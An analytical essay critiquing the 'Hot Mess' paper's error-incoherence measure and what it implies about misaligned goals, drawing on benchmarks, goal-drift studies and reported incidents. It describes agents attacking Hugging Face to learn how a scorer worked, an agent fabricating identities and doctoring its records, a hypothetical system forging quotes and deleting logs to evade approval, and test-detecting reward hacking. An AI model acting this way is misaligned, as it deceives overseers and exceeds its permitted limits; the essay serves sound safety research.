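Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". Their experiments measured how much of a model's error comes from differences between runs. Their conclusion also requires the premise that a system with a wrong goal would fail in the same way each time. That premise is easiest to check on the software tasks, because the measure reduces to a short formula there.

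### Tests that pass or fail

Suppose a model's repair fails a test with probability p. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the model's average score is 1 − p. That misses the target of 1 by p, so the squared bias is p². The variance of such a score is p × (1 − p), and the two parts add up to p, the failure rate. For several tests with failure probabilities pᵢ, one adds up the variances and divides by the total error:

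error-incoherence = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ Σ pᵢ = 1 − Σ pᵢ² ÷ Σ pᵢ

Error-incoherence is the chance that the model passes the test if someone picks one of its failures at random and runs that task again.

When every test has the same failure probability p, the formula gives 1 − p, the pass rate. The table shows four models on ten such tests.

| Chance of failing each test | Total squared bias | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
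|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The model that fails 20 per cent of the time has less bias and less variance than the one that fails 40 per cent of the time, and it is more reliable on every test, but its error-incoherence is higher. Error-incoherence also rises whenever a model cuts all its failure rates by the same proportion. It falls only if the model reduces its occasional failures faster than the ones that happen every time.

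The formula is exact for the SWE-bench measure within a single task. Across tasks, the tests must be weighted, because Hägele and colleagues first average the tests within each task. A test in a task with 50 tests therefore counts for a fiftieth of that task's average. For multiple-choice questions, the formula is exact under the Brier version if the model answers with only a letter and picks the same wrong letter whenever it gets a given question wrong. If its wrong answers are spread over several letters, error-incoherence is higher than the formula gives.

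It does not apply to the main GPQA results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models. Those models gave probabilities, which the team scored with the KL version. It also does not apply to bare letters scored with the KL version, which counts hardly any bias unless the wrong answer is the most common one.

This arithmetic weakens the finding that larger models fail more erratically on hard questions. That finding was based on bias falling faster than variance as the Qwen3 models grew, but a model that merely becomes more reliable at everything shows the same pattern. In the table, lowering the error rate from 80 to 60 per cent nearly halves the squared bias while the variance rises. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as the models improved, so that finding needs another explanation.

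The finding on length holds up better. Models generally made more errors on the tasks that took them longer. If all their failure rates had risen in proportion, error-incoherence would have fallen, but it rose. One possible exception is o3-mini on SWE-bench, whose benchmark score also rose as the number of actions grew. It performed badly overall, started with the lowest error-incoherence and showed the steepest rise. Greater success may explain part of that rise, although the official score counts only repairs that pass every test and may not track the share of tests passed.

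One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the length result was "trivially obvious". The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, and that there is no reason to expect consistent misalignment to increase with them, so variance must make up more of the error. This assumes that all ordinary mistakes count as variance, but they can also add to bias. In the table, a rise in the failure rate from 20 to 40 per cent adds 1.2 to the squared bias and only 0.8 to the variance.

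### Purpose within a run

Suppose that in 30 per cent of its runs, the hospital's purchasing system steers a contract to a favoured supplier. It forges a rival's quote, splits the order to stay below the limit for human approval, and deletes the log. In the other 70 per cent, it buys from the right supplier. If a researcher scores each run by which supplier won the contract, the system's error-incoherence is 0.7. If it carried out the same scheme just as deliberately in only 5 per cent of runs, the figure would be 0.95.

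A harmless mistake can get the opposite score. If the system always reads "box of 100" as a single glove, it will order too many gloves every time. Its error-incoherence is 0, which is supposed to indicate systematic misalignment, even though the system is only trying to fill the order.

The measure also ignores how failures within a run are connected. For example, suppose two agents each carry out five steps per run. In 30 per cent of runs, the first follows a plan that involves getting all five steps wrong, and in the rest it makes no errors. The second has a separate 30 per cent chance of getting each step wrong. Every step fails 30 per cent of the time for both agents, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.7. However, the first agent gets all five steps wrong, and so completes the plan, in 30 per cent of runs, while the second would do so by accident in only 0.24 per cent.

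In a reply to critics, one of the paper's co-authors distinguished the "cross-sample error-consistency" the team had studied from correlation between errors in a single transcript. The SWE-bench data would allow a first look at that correlation, since they record which tests failed together in each run. This would be only a rough guide, because a repair that stops the program from starting makes every test fail at once, even if the model had no plan.

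A goal that a model pursues only in certain conditions can count as either bias or variance. Suppose the purchasing system favours its supplier only when the prompt mentions the end of the financial year. If the researcher treats each prompt as a separate task, the system fails every time on those prompts and never on others, so error-incoherence is 0. If the researcher treats the prompts as versions of one task, as Hägele and colleagues did with their different sets of worked examples, the same behaviour adds variance. If none of the prompts mention it, the researcher finds no error.

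This last case is close to RobertM's complaint, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the "Hot Mess" paper rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. These are models that behave well under test while waiting to pursue another goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would consistently bring about one unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias. He is right if the test includes situations in which the schemer acts on its goal. Otherwise, researchers would see only its ordinary mistakes, which could vary as much as any other model's.

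A commenter who defended the measure argued for the inference more fully than the paper does. Some researchers fear that training will produce a very capable general problem-solver without firmly fixing its goal. Such a system could find the best way to its goal and would have little reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent. For example, an agent trained on a platform game learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. A system seems unlikely to pick a new goal for each run, because one that forgot its goal so easily would probably lose track of it during a run too. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against a capable system with a wrong goal.

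How strongly scattered errors count against a stable wrong goal depends on the task. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such a goal, and expects mostly scattered errors from 30 per cent of models with one and 60 per cent of models without one. Seeing scattered errors should then lower the estimate from 20 to about 11 per cent. But if scattered errors are equally likely in both kinds of model, the estimate should not change. They probably are about equally likely on chemistry questions, since a hidden wrong goal would not obviously lead a model to keep getting the same question wrong. The commenter called the results "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, but welcomed them as a first attempt to study the question.

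Another commenter pointed out that randomness can be purposeful. In many games the best strategy is to vary one's moves unpredictably, and a hospital inspector who visits wards at random is harder to deceive than one who follows a timetable. If there were two wards and a benchmark counted only one as correct, the inspector's sensible policy would register as an error that was half variance and half bias, entirely because the benchmark accepted only one answer.

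### The dispute on LessWrong

In a critique on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, RobertM mainly objected that the paper and its publicity used "incoherence" for a technical ratio and then drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, but it is unclear why that should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue goals against their interests.

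Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between instances and over time. His reply assumes that the variance comes from changing goals, but the share of variance measures only changes in outcomes. The purchasing system that cheats in 30 per cent of runs favours the same supplier every time it cheats.

The defender of the measure accepted the critique's remark that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. He said the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's behavior with the correct behavior. He saw no problem in either example, since the paper is about highly capable systems.

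RobertM also objected to the experiment with small networks that imitate an optimizer. Their bias came from a lack of ability, so RobertM argued that it is almost no evidence about a capable system that is inclined to do the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing and asked whether RobertM meant intention. The objection is reasonable, though its wording was unclear. A small network that stops far from the minimum has not adopted a different target, so a fall in bias as networks grow can't show that larger ones are less likely to adopt one.

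They also disagreed about the results on model size. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, then changed this to "remained unchanged or increased" in most of them after a commenter objected. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were less erratic than smaller ones on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and slightly more erratic on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's summary chart show a robust link between greater intelligence and greater error-incoherence. Those two are the survey of opinions and the small networks, whose variance comes from different starting points. The third setting, the only one that samples language models repeatedly, gave mixed results, so RobertM has the better case on this point.

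Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM start from different assumptions about whether such trends are informative about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein expects measurements to give better predictions than thought experiments, because scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its training loss, have often held from toy systems up to powerful models. RobertM doubts that anyone can extend trends from very small models far enough to infer how a superintelligence thinks. Even a perfectly reliable trend would only forecast the future value of the ratio, and more data points would not show what a high value implies about goals.

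### What the revisions changed

The criticism led to some changes. One author agreed that parts of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The table compares the original wording, as quoted in the critique, with the current version on Hägele and colleagues' blog.

| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
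|---|---|
| Models' failures on complex tasks are mostly "incoherent" | The same claim, limited to long tasks and described as the most robust finding |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| The results "are evidence" that failures may resemble industrial accidents | The results are "a piece of evidence" for this |
| A warning that incoherent AI can still cause serious harm | A warning that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets |

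The current version of the paper calls the measure "error-incoherence", as does the abstract on the conference website (without the hyphen). A later LessWrong post, *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, supports the narrower label and attributes much of the dispute to one word having several meanings.

But the paper's conclusions changed less than its vocabulary. The abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings and predicts less consistent pursuit of misaligned goals. The final section says that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". The new name makes it clearer what the team measured, but the prediction still depends on the unsupported inference that varied outcomes mean there is no stable goal.

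### Length, difficulty and the number of plausible answers

The median-length split compared attempts at the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain why the longer attempts were more erratic. Accuracy can't explain it either, because it was about the same in both halves.

A second, shorter critique on LessWrong accepts all this but suggests a different cause. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while a long argument can make more of them plausible. That would be a property of the question, whichever model was answering it.

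Suppose a model makes 15 short attempts at a chemistry question, giving the correct answer, A, nine times and B six times. In 15 long attempts, it again gives A nine times, but its six wrong answers are split equally among B, C and D. Under the Brier version, error-incoherence is 60 per cent for the short attempts and 73 per cent for the long ones, even though the model chose the right answer equally often in both.

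SWE-bench tests only pass or fail, so the explanation would have to be different there. A long series of edits may change more of a program, giving the model more ways to break it. If short repairs always fail the same one of two tests, their error-incoherence is 0. If long repairs also fail one test each time, but fail each equally often, their error-incoherence is 50 per cent, even though they pass the same share of tests.

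The length of a run also depends partly on what happens in it. A model that tries a wrong approach and then abandons it will write more than one that doesn't. Hägele and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that failed branches of reasoning bias the steps that follow. Different false starts could therefore lead to different answers, so the false starts would cause the variation as well as the extra length.

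To find out whether longer reasoning itself makes answers vary more, researchers have to control its length. The experiment with thinking budgets nearly does this, and in it more reasoning slightly lowered error-incoherence for most models. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) prolonged models' reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" and found that the answers varied more, but Hägele and colleagues caution that this may not reflect how models overthink on their own. A cleaner experiment would interrupt a model after randomly chosen amounts of reasoning and make it answer each time, so that neither the question nor the model determined the length.

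The cause of the scatter matters for predicting how future models will behave on longer tasks. If scatter comes from having many defensible answers, a job that takes weeks but has one clearly correct result might produce little of it. A hospital deciding which orders to check doesn't need to know the cause, only that the long runs are more erratic.

### Wrong rewards and faulty tests

Hägele and colleagues wanted unbiased, comparable measurements, so they chose tasks with well-defined targets and avoided using other language models as judges. They expect reward misspecification, a mismatch between what training rewards and what people want, to cause most of the errors of very capable models, but they believe it played no meaningful part in these tasks.

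Their experiments could miss this kind of failure. Suppose training rewards a coding model for passing tests, and the model learns to write code that detects the tests and returns the expected values. The code passes every test, so the SWE-bench measure records no error. The bias would show up only if someone checked whether the code does what its users wanted.

The paper's equation for bias adds the error in the reward to the model's average departure from that reward before squaring the total, so the two can partly cancel. For example, the hospital's reward might pull purchases 3 points too far towards low prices, while an unreliable model departs from the reward by an average of 2 points towards quality, with a variance of 4. Its overall bias is 1, its error is 1 + 4 = 5, and its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. A more capable model follows the reward exactly on average and has a variance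 of only 1. Its bias is 3, its error is 9 + 1 = 10, and its error-incoherence is 10 per cent. The more capable model therefore serves the hospital worse, and a trend measured on tasks with good rewards would not show this.

Faulty tests also make failures look consistent. The paper assumes for simplicity that its answer keys contain no mistakes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A test that no correct repair can pass has a failure probability of 1, so all of its error counts as bias. (A test that accepts only one of several correct repairs can add variance too, if the model sometimes happens to choose that one.)

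A few faulty tests can reverse a trend. Suppose a model fails each of nine sound tests 20 per cent of the time and always fails a tenth, faulty one. Its error-incoherence is 0.80 on the sound tests but 0.51 on all ten. A better model that fails each sound test only 5 per cent of the time scores 0.95 on the sound tests and 0.29 on all ten. Improvement lowers error-incoherence on the full set, even though it raises it on the sound tests, because the faulty test accounts for more of the remaining error. Wrong answer keys could have contributed in the same way to the fall in error-incoherence on the easiest MMLU questions, though nobody seems to have checked.

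### Errors that models share

Error-incoherence compares a model only with itself. Hägele and colleagues cite other work finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. One of these papers, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), warns that this similarity weakens arrangements in which one model evaluates another.

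A model can be erratic and still share its weaknesses with other models. Suppose two models each have four tests out of 20 that they fail half of the time, and they always pass the rest. Each model has an error-incoherence of 0.5, regardless of which four tests it fails. If both models have the same four, the second will fail, on average, half of the tests that the first fails. If the two sets of four are unrelated, it will fail about a tenth of them, and if the sets don't overlap, it will fail none of them.

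The hospital might therefore gain less than it expects from having a second model check the first one's orders. Running the first model again would catch half of the failures in this example, and a second model with the same weaknesses would do no better. Models can share weaknesses without sharing goals, because developers train them on much of the same text. Equally skilled models can also have different weaknesses. The paper cites Bui and colleagues (2025), who found that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 70 per cent of individual predictions when only the random seed differs.

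## Long-running agents in tests and in deployment

Hägele and colleagues stopped every software run within an hour. Developers now give agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line) jobs that take many hours or several days. If capable models have more consistent goals, as one line of research suggests, an agent should still be working towards the same goal at the end of a long job as at the beginning. If variation builds up with length, as the other suggests, the results of repeated attempts at the same job should vary more for long jobs than for short ones.

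Mazeika and colleagues' check with software logs doesn't settle this, because the model only read the logs and did not carry out a long task of its own.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone.

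METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives each agent six attempts per task and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose k is 1 and the horizon is two hours. On a half-hour task the odds are four to one, so the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. On an eight-hour task they are one to four, and it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is thus half an hour, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

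When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later measurements gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which has only a lower bound because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The values also depend on the choice of tasks, since GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes on an earlier set.

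According to METR, the 80 per cent horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon, so the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it can do reliably hasn't closed. If the 50 per cent horizon is four times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, as in the example, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to three hours.

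That gap need not come from differences between attempts, though. A model that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks might have a 50% chance of solving each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

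These fractions allow a rough estimate of error-incoherence, using the formula for pass-or-fail tests. If GPT-5 failed the mixed tasks half of the time, variance would make up about 17 per cent of its error, and no other failure rate on those tasks would raise the figure much. If it had a 50 per cent chance of failing every task, the figure would be 50 per cent. Six failed attempts are too few to show that GPT-5 can never do a task, since an agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail all six more than half of the time. Even so, most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks look repeatable.

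### Why a longer horizon fits either prediction

A model with a longer horizon fails less often on tasks of a given length. People then give it longer tasks, where new failures appear, and these can be of either kind. The table shows a hospital replacing its purchasing system with a better one. Each row covers ten jobs, and the system always completes the jobs not counted in that row.

| System and jobs | Jobs it always fails | Jobs it fails half of the time | Failure rate | Error-incoherence |
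|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, one-hour jobs | 3 | 2 | 40% | 12.5% |
| New system, one-hour jobs | 1 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| New system, eight-hour jobs, scattered failures | 1 | 6 | 40% | 37.5% |
| New system, eight-hour jobs, repeated failures | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |

The new system is better at one-hour jobs, so the hospital starts giving it eight-hour jobs, and the failure rate returns to its original level. Whether its failures are now more erratic than the old system's depends on which of the last two rows applies. Both rows have the same success rate, so measuring the system's time horizon can't show which one it is.

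*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is some evidence that models are learning to correct small errors before they build up. But better correction doesn't determine which kind of failure remains, since a model can reliably correct its course toward the wrong goal.

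### Carrying out a plan that somebody else made

Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as persistence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Later turns required no knowledge beyond what the first turn required, however long the task ran.

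If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and can never recover from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half of the time is

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of steps from 69 to 693. The gain would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason first. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns, so size helped on this task even when first-turn accuracy had little room to improve. But even Qwen3 32B had the wrong total in more than half of the samples within 15 turns.

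Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, and increasing model size didn't remove the effect. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, it is more likely to make a mistake when the text already contains many.

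Qwen3 no longer showed the effect when thinking was switched on. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained the model to succeed at tasks and not merely to continue a text, or because the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so that it approached each turn afresh.

In self-conditioning, an agent imitates its own past mistakes, so a chance error early in a run makes further errors more likely. A run that starts without errors stays accurate and ends with a very different result, as Hägele and colleagues would expect. The errors in the bad run cluster together, and they might look planned even though they come from imitation. Errors that occur together in a run are therefore weak evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal, unless they also serve a common end.

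In another test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add as many as 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Taking a majority vote among several answers lengthened these lists only slightly for models without reasoning. If the wrong totals were scattered over many values, the correct total could win the vote with far less than half of the answers. The small gain therefore suggests that models either often repeated the same wrong total or hardly ever reached the right one. Sinha and colleagues didn't divide the error into bias and variance, so we can't tell which from their results.

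They say that success at the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because the task offers no choice of actions and gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of household tasks, web research and online shopping.

### Drifting away from a goal

Unlike a model adding numbers, the agents studied in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) have a reason to prefer a different goal. The paper defines goal drift as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when the environment offers a competing goal, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own.

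Suppose a hospital tells its purchasing system to minimise waste, and suppliers keep sending the system messages urging it to minimise cost. If the system gradually starts buying in bulk, it is drifting in the first sense. It drifts in the second sense if the hospital first has it save money to pay for storage that reduces waste, and it keeps saving as an end in itself once it has the money. The baseline matters in both cases, because a system that would have bought in bulk anyway hasn't drifted.

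All the agents that Arike and colleagues evaluated tended to drift more from their goal when they had to adapt over long periods under adversarial pressure. Agents of different capability differed greatly in how well they kept to the goal. Further experiments suggested a cause similar to self-conditioning, since agents became more likely to follow the pattern of their earlier behaviour as their context grew longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on this work, also treats pressure from the context as a threat to an agent's goals.

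Drift has a direction, unlike a slip in addition. If the purchasing system always shifts from reducing waste to reducing cost, a researcher who compares many runs with the hospital's instructions will find a systematic error, even though the system started each run with the right goal. If it shifts only in runs where it happens to make a few bulk purchases early on, the drift will produce variance instead. Neither result requires a hidden preference for low costs from the start.

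### Simulated businesses

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a more open-ended test of persistence, Backlund and Petersson had agents run a small business, a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long periods. *Inherited Goal Drift* summarises the finding as catastrophic failures, even in capable models, over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

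Researchers have since built many variants. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five others from 2026, which simulate online shops, a warehouse shared by several stores, and a supermarket. Vending-Bench 2 extends the original to a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one machine.

These simulations mainly score agents by how much money they make, and it is hard to infer coherence from that. An agent that always makes $1,000 has the same average as one that makes $5,000 in one run out of five and nothing in the others. A newer model may also earn more because it negotiates better, without pursuing its goal any more consistently. *AutoVend* acknowledges that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and some newer simulations trace gains and losses to particular actions.

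Declining profits don't necessarily mean worsening decisions, because a seller's choices affect its stock and cash long after it makes them. If an agent buys too much stock in the second week, it may run short of cash in the tenth, even if every later decision was sensible. To test whether the agent had deteriorated, researchers could give the same business at week ten to a fresh copy of the model. The copy would do much better if the agent's long history had caused the decline, and equally badly if the early purchase had.

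### The same task several times

Shorter tasks are better suited to measuring differences between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five attempts at each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the others contained errors.

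The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Runs still differed, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which token scores highest. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order.

To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, the researchers averaged

(2 × success rate − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that succeeds every time on a task scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Success rates of 10 and 90 per cent both give 0.64, and a success rate of 50 per cent gives 0. Unlike error-incoherence, the score therefore depends on variance alone.

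Smaller models often scored at least as high on consistency as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The formula offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. When a model's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 50 per cent, its consistency score on that task falls to zero and recovers only if the model improves further. Some small models may score high just because they fail more consistently, so the result doesn't show that small models pursue goals more steadily.

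As GAIA's tasks got harder, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. The researchers had expected tasks of medium difficulty to produce the least consistent results. Some models thus fail hard tasks consistently, at least as measured by pass or fail, while others become more erratic. These results are hard to reconcile with a single rule relating difficulty to consistency.

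In τ-bench, the newest models kept more closely to rules such as checking a customer's identity or refusing unauthorised changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in all models. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines why agents that operate a computer get different results on different runs. Among other things, it measures how likely an agent is to complete the same task several times in a row. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a 90 per cent chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task, while an agent that completes each task 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance.

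The study considers three sources of variation: randomness in the model or its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. Ambiguity is easy to mistake for inconsistency in the agent. If a hospital asks for "the usual gloves" and has bought two brands before, an agent may reasonably choose either. A test that accepts only one brand will record variance caused by the ambiguous instruction.

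### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Benchmarks record whether an agent finished its task, but not always what else it did. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work separately, but many of them found a way to communicate, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for METR and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

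About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that may affect 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test. They began looking for other ways to make the automatic scorer pass them, which led to the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

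Within runs, this conduct was clearly purposeful. Agents divided up the work, shared what they learned and kept working for days. One agent with little computing budget left passed its notes to a successor with much more, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

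Within hours, agents had found answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject them. They also duplicated each other's work and sometimes came into conflict. Because the agents pursued a persistent aim while making a serious error, the incident is hard to classify as either a consistent pursuit of a goal or an industrial accident.

How much the conduct varied between runs depends on which agents you count. OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents it launched, so the first row assumes the minimum of 20,000.

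| Group of agents | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test | at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the main message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents active there for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

If joining the attack counts as the error, error-incoherence is above 96 per cent for the first group and below 10 per cent for the last. Joining looks like a rare lapse across all agents, but it looks nearly universal among those in the right circumstances. Most agents in the first group may have behaved well only because they never found the message board.

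The last row overstates the evidence for a shared disposition, because the agents influenced one another. Hundreds of agents following one another's lead are weaker evidence than hundreds of separate decisions would be. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that led back to the same coordinator. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The agents also didn't all act alike, since at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

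The investigation could not compare these agents with the rest, because about 1,200 of the roughly 1,300 runs the team reviewed came from a search for agents that had used the message board. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

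### AISI's count

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month but could count every run. It was testing seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access turned on and the developers' anti-hacking filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

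| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the code's reviewer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI attributes this conduct to persistence, since the agent was still trying to solve its assigned challenge and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

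This resembles the hypothetical purchasing system that schemes in only some of its runs. When runs are scored by whether they contained an unsanctioned action, Mythos 5 has an error-incoherence of 79 per cent, even though its worst run was clearly purposeful.

The counts are too small, and the actions too closely connected, to give reliable rates. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they reflect far fewer than 19 independent decisions. That agent also left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the ten runs weren't fully independent either.

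Conditions also differed between runs. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, so part of the variation may come from the prompts rather than chance. But the faulty prompts don't explain everything, because some agents that had the necessary instructions behaved the same way. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting real people, and whether they sometimes thought this was part of the test.

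The table shows that a capable model can keep pursuing an assigned goal while ignoring the limits that people expected it to observe. These agents failed by pursuing the goal too far, unlike the agents in the goal-drift experiments, which drifted away from theirs. The table can't show a trend with capability, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both very capable models from different developers, and AISI's summary doesn't break down the results for the other five.

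### Which failures become incidents

Purposeful failures are more likely to attract attention than aimless ones. An agent that loses track of its task and repeats the same command for six hours wastes money, but it seldom breaks into another company's systems. Suppose that out of 10,000 failed runs, 9,900 are aimless and 100 are purposeful. If one in a thousand aimless failures and half of the purposeful ones cause a public incident, there will be about 60 incidents, 50 of them from purposeful failures. Someone who knew only about the incidents would conclude that five in six failures are purposeful, when only one in a hundred is.

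Journalists select further from what investigators report. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) mentioned that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but focused on the most dramatic behavior of the 1,200 that found one another.

The incidents matter even though they were selected. The Hugging Face attack is well documented, and it alone refutes the claim that current agents are too erratic to pursue an unwanted course of action for days. A hospital also has to plan for the worst run, not just the typical one. But to estimate what share of failures are purposeful, and whether that share grows with capability, researchers would have to classify every failure in a large set of separate runs, including the ordinary ones. AISI's count comes closest, but AISI looked for unsanctioned actions and did not classify the ordinary failures.
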